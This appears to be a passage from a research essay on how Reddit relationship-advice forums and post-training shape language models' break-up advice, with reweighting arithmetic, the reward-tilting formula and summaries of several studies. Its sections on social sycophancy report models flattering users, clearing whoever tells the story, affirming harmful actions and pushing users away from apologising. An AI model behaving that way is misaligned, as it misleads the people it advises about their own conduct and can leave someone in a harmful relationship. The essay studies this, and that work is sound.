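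The researchers would then compare each model's base rates with survey figures. They would also ask each model for advice on the same set of stories and record how often it recommended leaving. Some of the stories should have hardly any detail, since an assumed base rate matters most in those cases.

If removing the forums improved the model's base-rate estimates and made break-up advice rarer, the forums would be at least partly responsible for both problems. If only the advice changed, the model probably learned norms or a manner of replying from the forums. If nothing changed, the forums might still contribute to the skew, because novels, blogs and advice columns could also produce it. Removing any one source would then have little effect, just as removing one of the 10,000 threads did.

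### Reweighting the forum

If the mix of situations does turn out to matter, the standard correction is to count some posts more and others less. Each type of post gets the weight:

w = P(population) / P(corpus)

In the earlier example, severe problems were 5% of all relationship problems but 200 of the forum's 675 posts, or about 30%. Each severe post therefore gets a weight of 0.05 / (200/675), or about 0.17, and each ordinary post gets a weight of 0.95 / (475/675), or about 1.35. The severe posts then count as about 34 posts and the ordinary ones as about 641, so severe problems again make up 5% of the total. A developer could apply the weights by multiplying each post's loss by its weight, or by showing the model each severe post about one eighth as often as each ordinary one.

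The weights depend on the assumption that 5% of problems are severe, which can't be checked using the forum's posts alone. If the true share were 15%, the weights would be about 0.51 for severe problems and 1.21 for the rest. Choosing between 5% and 15% requires a survey that uses the same definition of a severe problem as whoever labelled the posts. The developer also has to choose which population to match. In the earlier example, about 12% of the problems people brought to a chatbot were severe, so weights that restore 5% would be slightly wrong for the chatbot's users.

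Reweighting cannot recover situations that nobody posted. The ordinary problems that people do post are probably the more upsetting ones, so giving them more weight may replace one unrepresentative group with another. Rare posts may also need very large weights. If couples married for more than twenty years are 20% of the population but write only 0.2% of posts, each of their posts would need a weight of 100, and the model might memorise a few stories instead of learning what long marriages are like.

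Reweighting posts also doesn't change the replies to them. Suppose the winning advice is to break up in 80% of severe cases and 44% of ordinary ones. Reweighting reduces the overall share of break-up advice from about 55% to 46%, but the share for ordinary problems stays at 44%. A model that can tell from the story that a problem is ordinary would learn that 44% rate with or without reweighting. The correction mainly helps when the user leaves out details that show how serious the problem is, as in the message about the anniversary.

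To correct the answers, a developer would need to know what a representative group of people would advise in the same cases. Weighting replies by the commenters' age or marital status might help a little, but most commenters don't state these, and Reddit doesn't reveal who voted. Adding text might be more effective than reweighting it. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples changed behaviour more than removing discussion of AI did. For personal advice, the equivalent would be survey reports and accounts of couples who resolved an ordinary quarrel, and the five-version experiment could add a sixth version that includes them.

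## What post-training changes and what it leaves

A base model trained on thousands of advice threads might continue a story about a forgotten anniversary with "leave him". Users rarely see that continuation because they use chatbots, which have gone through post-training. Post-training can make such advice rarer without changing what the model has learned about how serious forgotten anniversaries usually are.

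### How a reward changes the odds

In reward-based post-training, a developer wants answers that score highly but doesn't want the model to stray too far from its earlier behaviour. Training therefore maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the new answer probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best possible result is:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y) / β)

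x is the user's message and y is a possible answer. π_ref(y|x) is the probability of y before this training, and π*(y|x) is its probability afterwards. The reward r(x,y) is the answer's score, usually from a reward model. A small β makes the penalty weak, so the reward has more influence. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products still have to be scaled to add up to 1. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives an equivalent formula and notes that direct preference optimization has the same objective.

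With only two possible answers, the formula multiplies the odds of "leave" by exp((r_leave − r_talk) / β). Suppose the model outputs "leave" 60% of the time before this training, the reward is 1 higher for "talk" than for "leave", and β is 0.5. The old odds are 1.5, and the multiplier is exp(−2), or about 0.135. The new odds are about 0.2, so "leave" falls to about 17%. If "leave" had started at 90%, the same multiplier would reduce it to about 55%.

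Suppose the 60% was for a forgotten anniversary and the 90% was for a partner who makes threats. A reward that ignores severity cuts the odds by the same factor in both cases, so the model tells the person in danger to leave little more than half the time. A reward that favoured "talk" only in the trivial case would not change the 90%. But the reward model can learn this distinction only if raters can tell trivial cases from dangerous ones, and they see only the user's side of the story.

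The formula also doesn't include the true base rate, so training can reflect that rate only if raters know it and apply it. If raters prefer "talk" because it sounds kinder, they will prefer it whether 5% or 50% of forgotten anniversaries come with serious trouble, and the model will change in the same way in both cases.

### Break-up advice from Reddit and from models

Assistants recommend break-ups less often than Reddit users do. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen gave four models 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, written between October 2025 and January 2026. The models received the text of each post without its title or any instructions. Van Nuenen compared their answers with the highest-voted comment on each post, ignoring comments that scored below five or were shorter than 200 characters.

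The main measure is the leave ratio. It is the number of words and phrases such as "break up" and "walk away", divided by the total number of these and phrases such as "communicate" and "work through". The certainty ratio similarly compares words like "definitely" with hedges like "might".

| | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 high-consensus posts | Certainty ratio, all posts | Therapy words per 1,000 tokens, all posts |
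|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comments | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 11.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 9.5 |

"You don't have to leave" counts as leave language, and a long answer that discusses both options equally scores 0.5, so a leave ratio of 0.58 doesn't mean that 58% of comments recommended leaving. The direction of the difference is still right. When two people compared 50 pairs of answers, they judged the Reddit comment more in favour of leaving in 76% of cases.

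In the 153 high-consensus posts, at least 70% of the qualifying comments contained leave language. The gap between Reddit and the models was wider in these posts, and van Nuenen concludes that there is a limit to how directive the models will be, however clear the case.

The figures support this only in part. The odds of leave language to stay language were roughly twice as high on the high-consensus posts as on all posts for every model, so the models did respond to the situation. The commenters' odds rose nearly fivefold, but van Nuenen had chosen these threads because their comments were full of leave language. On 891 posts that all four models had classified as involving harm, the commenters' leave ratio was only a little higher than usual, at 0.64, while the models' averaged 0.39. The models' odds rose by a factor of about 1.5 on these posts, compared with 1.3 for the commenters, so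 each group looks more responsive on the posts selected by its own judgments.

The difference in level remains regardless of which posts one chooses, and it could matter a great deal. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling and told her to start planning her exit. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. The commenters had heard only one side, but if her account was accurate, the model's advice could have kept her in a dangerous situation.

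Van Nuenen also gave the models 500 of the posts and asked them to respond as a commenter on the forum would. This closed 38% of the gap with the forum in recommendations to leave and 48% of the gap in hedging. When one man wrote that he had waited six years for a commitment, DeepSeek told him to "DUMP HER", while GPT-4.1-nano continued to hedge. But Reddit's commenters often give explicit permission ("you can leave"), whereas the models offer sympathy ("that sounds really hard"), and asking them to imitate the forum widened this difference by 77%.

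So at least some models have learned the forum's norms but don't apply them by default. This doesn't establish that post-training is the reason, because Van Nuenen tested no base models. Van Nuenen also chose the four assistants partly for their low cost, so the leading models might behave differently. The study also has no sample of ordinary human advice. Top comments are an extreme comparison, since voting favours the most popular opinion and George Shao's data suggest that break-up advice has become more common in top comments. A model that differs greatly from them could still give advice similar to what most people's friends would say.

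### The same model before and after

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, provide the missing comparison with a base model. They gave 1,652 situations to the versions of OLMo 3 7B released after each stage of training. A language model sorted the replies into five types: reassurance that supports the person's own judgment, constructive challenge, neutral practical help, comfort that encourages a mistaken view, and harshness that offers no way forward.

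The reassuring type made up 26.9% of the base model's replies, 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 78.2% after direct preference optimization, and 74.0% in the finished assistant. Most of the increase therefore came from imitating example answers, before any preference training. Fine-tuning multiplied the odds of a reassuring reply by about 6.4, and preference training by only about 1.5. The reward formula may explain a fairly small part of why assistants sound as they do, although Kumar and colleagues caution that comparing released versions doesn't isolate the effect of each training objective.

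The leading models were even more uniform. On 1,280 Reddit situations, between 91.3% and 99.8% of the replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were of the reassuring type, compared with 46.2% of the human replies that Reddit users had upvoted. These figures show that post-training can greatly change how a model gives advice, but they don't measure how often it recommends breaking up, because a reassuring reply can still recommend leaving.

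Training the assistant to imitate Reddit again did not improve its replies. All three methods tried made the replies about as varied as the human ones, but where the human reply had been a constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of the imitations were merely harsh. When 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the replies, they placed each imitating model's replies above the ordinary assistant's only about a quarter of the time.

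The researchers also looked for information that the assistant had but didn't use. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state just before it replied, to predict whether the situation called for support, challenge or practical help. They treated the human reply's approach as the right one, after replacing harsh and enabling replies with their constructive equivalents. The classifier was right 65.4% of the time, averaged over the three approaches, while the model's replies matched the right approach only 30.8% of the time. For situations that called for a challenge, the figures were 75% and 5%.

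The numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that post-training has hidden this knowledge. A classifier given only the model's initial encoding of the user's words reached 59.9%, so much of the information was in the message itself. A classifier can also find a pattern that doesn't affect the model's reply.

### Siding with the person who asks

Post-training makes assistants gentler, but it may also make them more partial to the user. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for social sycophancy, meaning that a model protects the user's self-image too much. They compared the models' answers to 3,027 requests for advice with crowdsourced human answers. The models validated the user's feelings in 72% of answers, compared with 22% for people. They avoided direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21%, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88%, compared with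 60%. Someone who writes that a forgotten anniversary proves their partner doesn't care may therefore get sympathy and tips, but no challenge to that conclusion.

GPT-4o assigned these labels. They matched the majority vote of three human annotators at least 83% of the time, which is good enough for differences this large.

To distinguish flattery from an unusual moral view, the researchers took 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had judged the writer not at fault, and used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other person's side. A model with consistent values should clear only one of the two narrators. On average, the models cleared both in 48% of the pairs.

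Cheng and colleagues assume that people would support only one side, whatever their values. That is true of someone who knows both stories describe the same quarrel, but the models judged each story separately, as Reddit's readers do, and those readers also judge most writers not to be at fault. The 48% therefore shows that models favour whoever is writing, but not that they do so more than forum readers would. The tendency may also vary with the kind of model. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found less of it in DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers.

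An earlier version of the benchmark, in *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), came closer to measuring break-up advice. It measured how often replies suggested only coping, reflecting or talking, and nothing that would materially change the user's situation. On average across eight models, 53% of replies did this, compared with 17% of human replies. In one case, the user's boyfriend had been lying and taking the user's medication. The human reply advised ending the relationship, while GPT-4o suggested open communication and professional help.

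*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the largest study of the consequences, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. It reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over three sets of prompts. For general advice, the models' rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39%. The models also affirmed 47% of statements about harmful actions such as forging a signature.

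The remaining prompts were posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the top comment blamed the writer, and the models cleared the writer in 51% of them. The human rate was zero because the researchers selected only posts with that verdict. The forum clears most writers, so a model that had learned only this base rate and cleared everyone would have scored 100%. Some of the 51% may therefore be ordinary error in hard cases rather than flattery. However, the result still held when the researchers used judgments from online workers instead of Reddit's.

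The study then tested how such answers affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a post that the forum had condemned, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The 2025 version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* describes the chatbot as GPT-4o with instructions to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

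Participants who talked to the supportive chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends than those who talked to the critical one. The effects were larger in the imagined situations, at 43% to 62% for being in the right and 21% to 28% for willingness to make amends. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person didn't reduce its influence, even though they trusted it less.

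The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the difference could come partly from criticism making people more apologetic. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts either, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments still show that a one-sided chatbot can change how people see a quarrel, so its partiality matters even when it never mentions breaking up.

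A chatbot can agree with a user that their partner behaved badly and still suggest a calm conversation rather than a break-up. It might also support a user who says they have already decided to leave. Its advice would then depend on what the user hopes to hear, whereas forum advice depends more on what voters like.

### Who supplies the preferences

People's ratings could explain much of this. In the first of two studies in *When AI Gives Advice*, 161 raters compared models' answers with Reddit comments on 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, raters saw the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without knowing which was which. They ranked both models above both comments, and by a wider margin when they considered the long-term benefit. They rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on nearly every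 quality, but found it slightly more eager to please.

The raters were teachers, coaches, counsellors and human resources staff. The researchers call them experts but admit that they may not technically be. Questions about self-discipline also give forum users little reason to recommend a break-up, so the result may not carry over to relationship advice.

Raters' preferences depended partly on presentation. In the second study, 49 raters compared edited versions of the answers. The top Reddit comments ranked best overall, ahead of edited GPT-4o answers, after a language model revised them while trying to keep their message. The revision also lengthened them from about 113 words to 317. If raters reward thoroughness and polish, a reward model will learn to reward them too, regardless of the advice itself.

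Little is public about who rates answers for current chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do this for an early assistant. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, about three quarters were under 35, much like the readers of r/AmITheAsshole. Filipinos and Bangladeshis outnumbered Americans, so the ratings didn't come from the same population as the forum's votes. But 40 people is a very small group to decide what a good answer is.

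Post-training can also use ratings from a chatbot's users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter people, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. People choose whether to click these buttons, so the ratings are a self-selected sample, as forum votes are. But chatbot users are rating advice about their own quarrels, so they have a stronger reason than forum voters, who judge other people's, to reward an answer that takes their side.

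Such preferences can teach a model to flatter. Cheng and colleagues found that preference datasets used in post-training reward socially sycophantic answers. Participants in the *Science* experiments rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return for similar advice. A 2024 Anthropic paper, quoted in O'Brien's (2026) *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’*, describes sycophancy as a general behaviour of AI assistants, "likely driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses".

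What raters prefer also depends on the question they are asked. Kumar and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 3 on model-written replies that took the same approach as the human advice, then rewarded it for quality. According to language-model judges, the resulting model challenged the user in 51% of the cases that warranted it and only 6.4% of those that didn't. This is evidence that a model trained with a reward can still adapt its advice to the situation.

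When 159 raters were asked which reply the advice seeker would want now, they had no clear preference between this model and the standard assistant. They ranked the new model higher 56.3% of the time when asked which reply would help more in the longer term. They also thought its replies were slightly more likely to do harm, which the language-model judges had not predicted. Nobody followed up with the advice seekers, so even the long-term ratings are guesses about what would help them.

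### What developers say about personal decisions

Some of the reluctance to recommend break-ups is deliberate. In an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT should not answer questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and should instead help the user think the decision through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons.

Other guidance is broadly similar. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told them not to be sycophantic. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to avoid flattery and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. This is a reasonable position for a company whose chatbot gets one side of a stranger's story. But it is based on a view about who should decide, and gives the model no information about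 how often relationships like the user's are in serious trouble.

Under the reward formula, such a policy could make recommendations rarer without changing the balance between them. Suppose a model would say "leave" 60% of the time, "talk" 30%, and ask questions in the other 10%. The developer rewards questions by 1 more than either recommendation, with β still at 0.5. Questions then rise to about 45%, while "leave" falls to 37% and "talk" to 18%, so "leave" is still twice as likely as "talk". Weighing pros and cons also requires some idea of how likely each outcome is. If a model has taken its base rates from a forum, they could affect which risks it lists and which questions it asks first.

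The models' behaviour can also differ from the guidance. OpenAI reported that it had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, yet GPT-5 was among the 11 models in *ELEPHANT*. O'Brien reports that when the *Science* study appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI did not comment on it directly but pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy.

### How the range of answers narrows

Post-training can also turn a modest preference into near-unanimity. Suppose 60% of raters prefer "talk" to "leave". By the calculation used earlier for forum votes, a reward model fitted to their individual choices would score "talk" about 0.4 higher. If the language model initially chose each answer half the time, training would make it say "talk" 69% of the time with β = 0.5 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. A thread with 101 voters amplifies a 60% majority to the same 98%.

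Dierking and colleagues tested how far this narrowing goes. They used everyday decisions between two reasonable options that reflect opposing values, such as personal independence and loyalty to the group, and trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, even those about work and family when training had excluded these topics.

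The models also became worse at presenting the other side on request. As training continued, they more often gave the trained answer even when the prompt told them to follow the opposing value. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched that value. The decline came later when the models wrote freely instead of choosing an option, and for a while some could still argue for a position they no longer selected. If the same happens with advice, a user who asks for the case for leaving might get a weak one.

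The loss was partly reversible. After a little extra training in matching answers to values, Llama 3.1's ability to follow either side rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default stayed largely the same. The experiment shows what post-training can do, but it doesn't measure how much current chatbots have lost, because its training was deliberately one-sided and developers of real assistants combine many aims.

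Dierking and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the developer specifies how often each perspective should appear. If ordinary training would produce perspective s with probability p(s), and the target is q(s), the best compromise is proportional to p(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α. The strength α ranges from 0, where the target has no effect, to 1, where the result matches it exactly. For example, if "leave" appears 17% of the time after ordinary training and the target is 40%, setting α to 0.5 gives 27%.

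Somebody still has to choose the 40% target, and a forum's votes would be a poor source for it. The practical version of the method also matches the target across all relevant questions together, so a model could meet it by recommending break-ups to the wrong 40% of users.

### Correction, mask or replacement

The fall in break-up advice has three possible readings. Post-training may correct the forum's skew, hide it, or put another skew in its place.

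If post-training corrected the skew, advice to leave would become rarer mainly where leaving is unnecessary. A lower overall rate is poor evidence that this has happened. In the earlier examples, severe cases made up 12% of the relationship problems that people brought to a chatbot, and the forum's winning advice was to leave in 80% of severe cases and 44% of ordinary ones. A reward that ignores severity, with the same odds multiplier of 0.135, would reduce these rates to 35% and 10%. The model would then tell about 13% of users to leave, close to the 12% with severe problems. But two thirds of the people it told to leave would have ordinary problems, and it would tell most people with severe problems to talk.

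Real assistants are probably better than this, because they use more language about leaving when a situation looks harmful. Their advice may also suit ordinary quarrels better than the forum's does, though nobody has compared it with what a representative group of people would recommend. But post-training doesn't seem to correct the underlying base rates, since Plečko and colleagues found that instruction tuning made little difference to models' poor knowledge of how common things are.

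That finding fits the idea of a mask, as does the return of some of the forum's voice when van Nuenen asked for it. But a model's imitation of a Reddit commenter may not reflect its own assumptions. A better test would compare the base and finished versions of one model. Each would estimate how often a forgotten anniversary comes with serious trouble, then advise the same couple. If the estimates matched and only the advice differed, post-training would be hiding any skew in the estimates.

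The argument that post-training replaces what models learn from forums is strongest for the manner of advice. During post-training, the share of OLMo 3's replies that offered reassurance rose from about a quarter to about three quarters, and preference data reward answers that flatter the user. The forum also tends to find no fault with whoever tells the story, so partiality towards the asker is not entirely new. But a forum has thousands of readers with no stake in the quarrel, and some of them will call the writer selfish. A chatbot's user usually gets only one answer, and it comes from a model that was rewarded in training for pleasing users.

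Hiding and replacement can both happen in the same answer. A model may tell someone whose partner forgot their anniversary that their hurt is understandable and that they should talk to their partner. This is gentler than the forum's advice and probably better. But the answer may still treat the forgotten anniversary as a sign of a failing relationship, and the user can't easily tell whether that assumption came from couples in general or from the couples people post about on Reddit.
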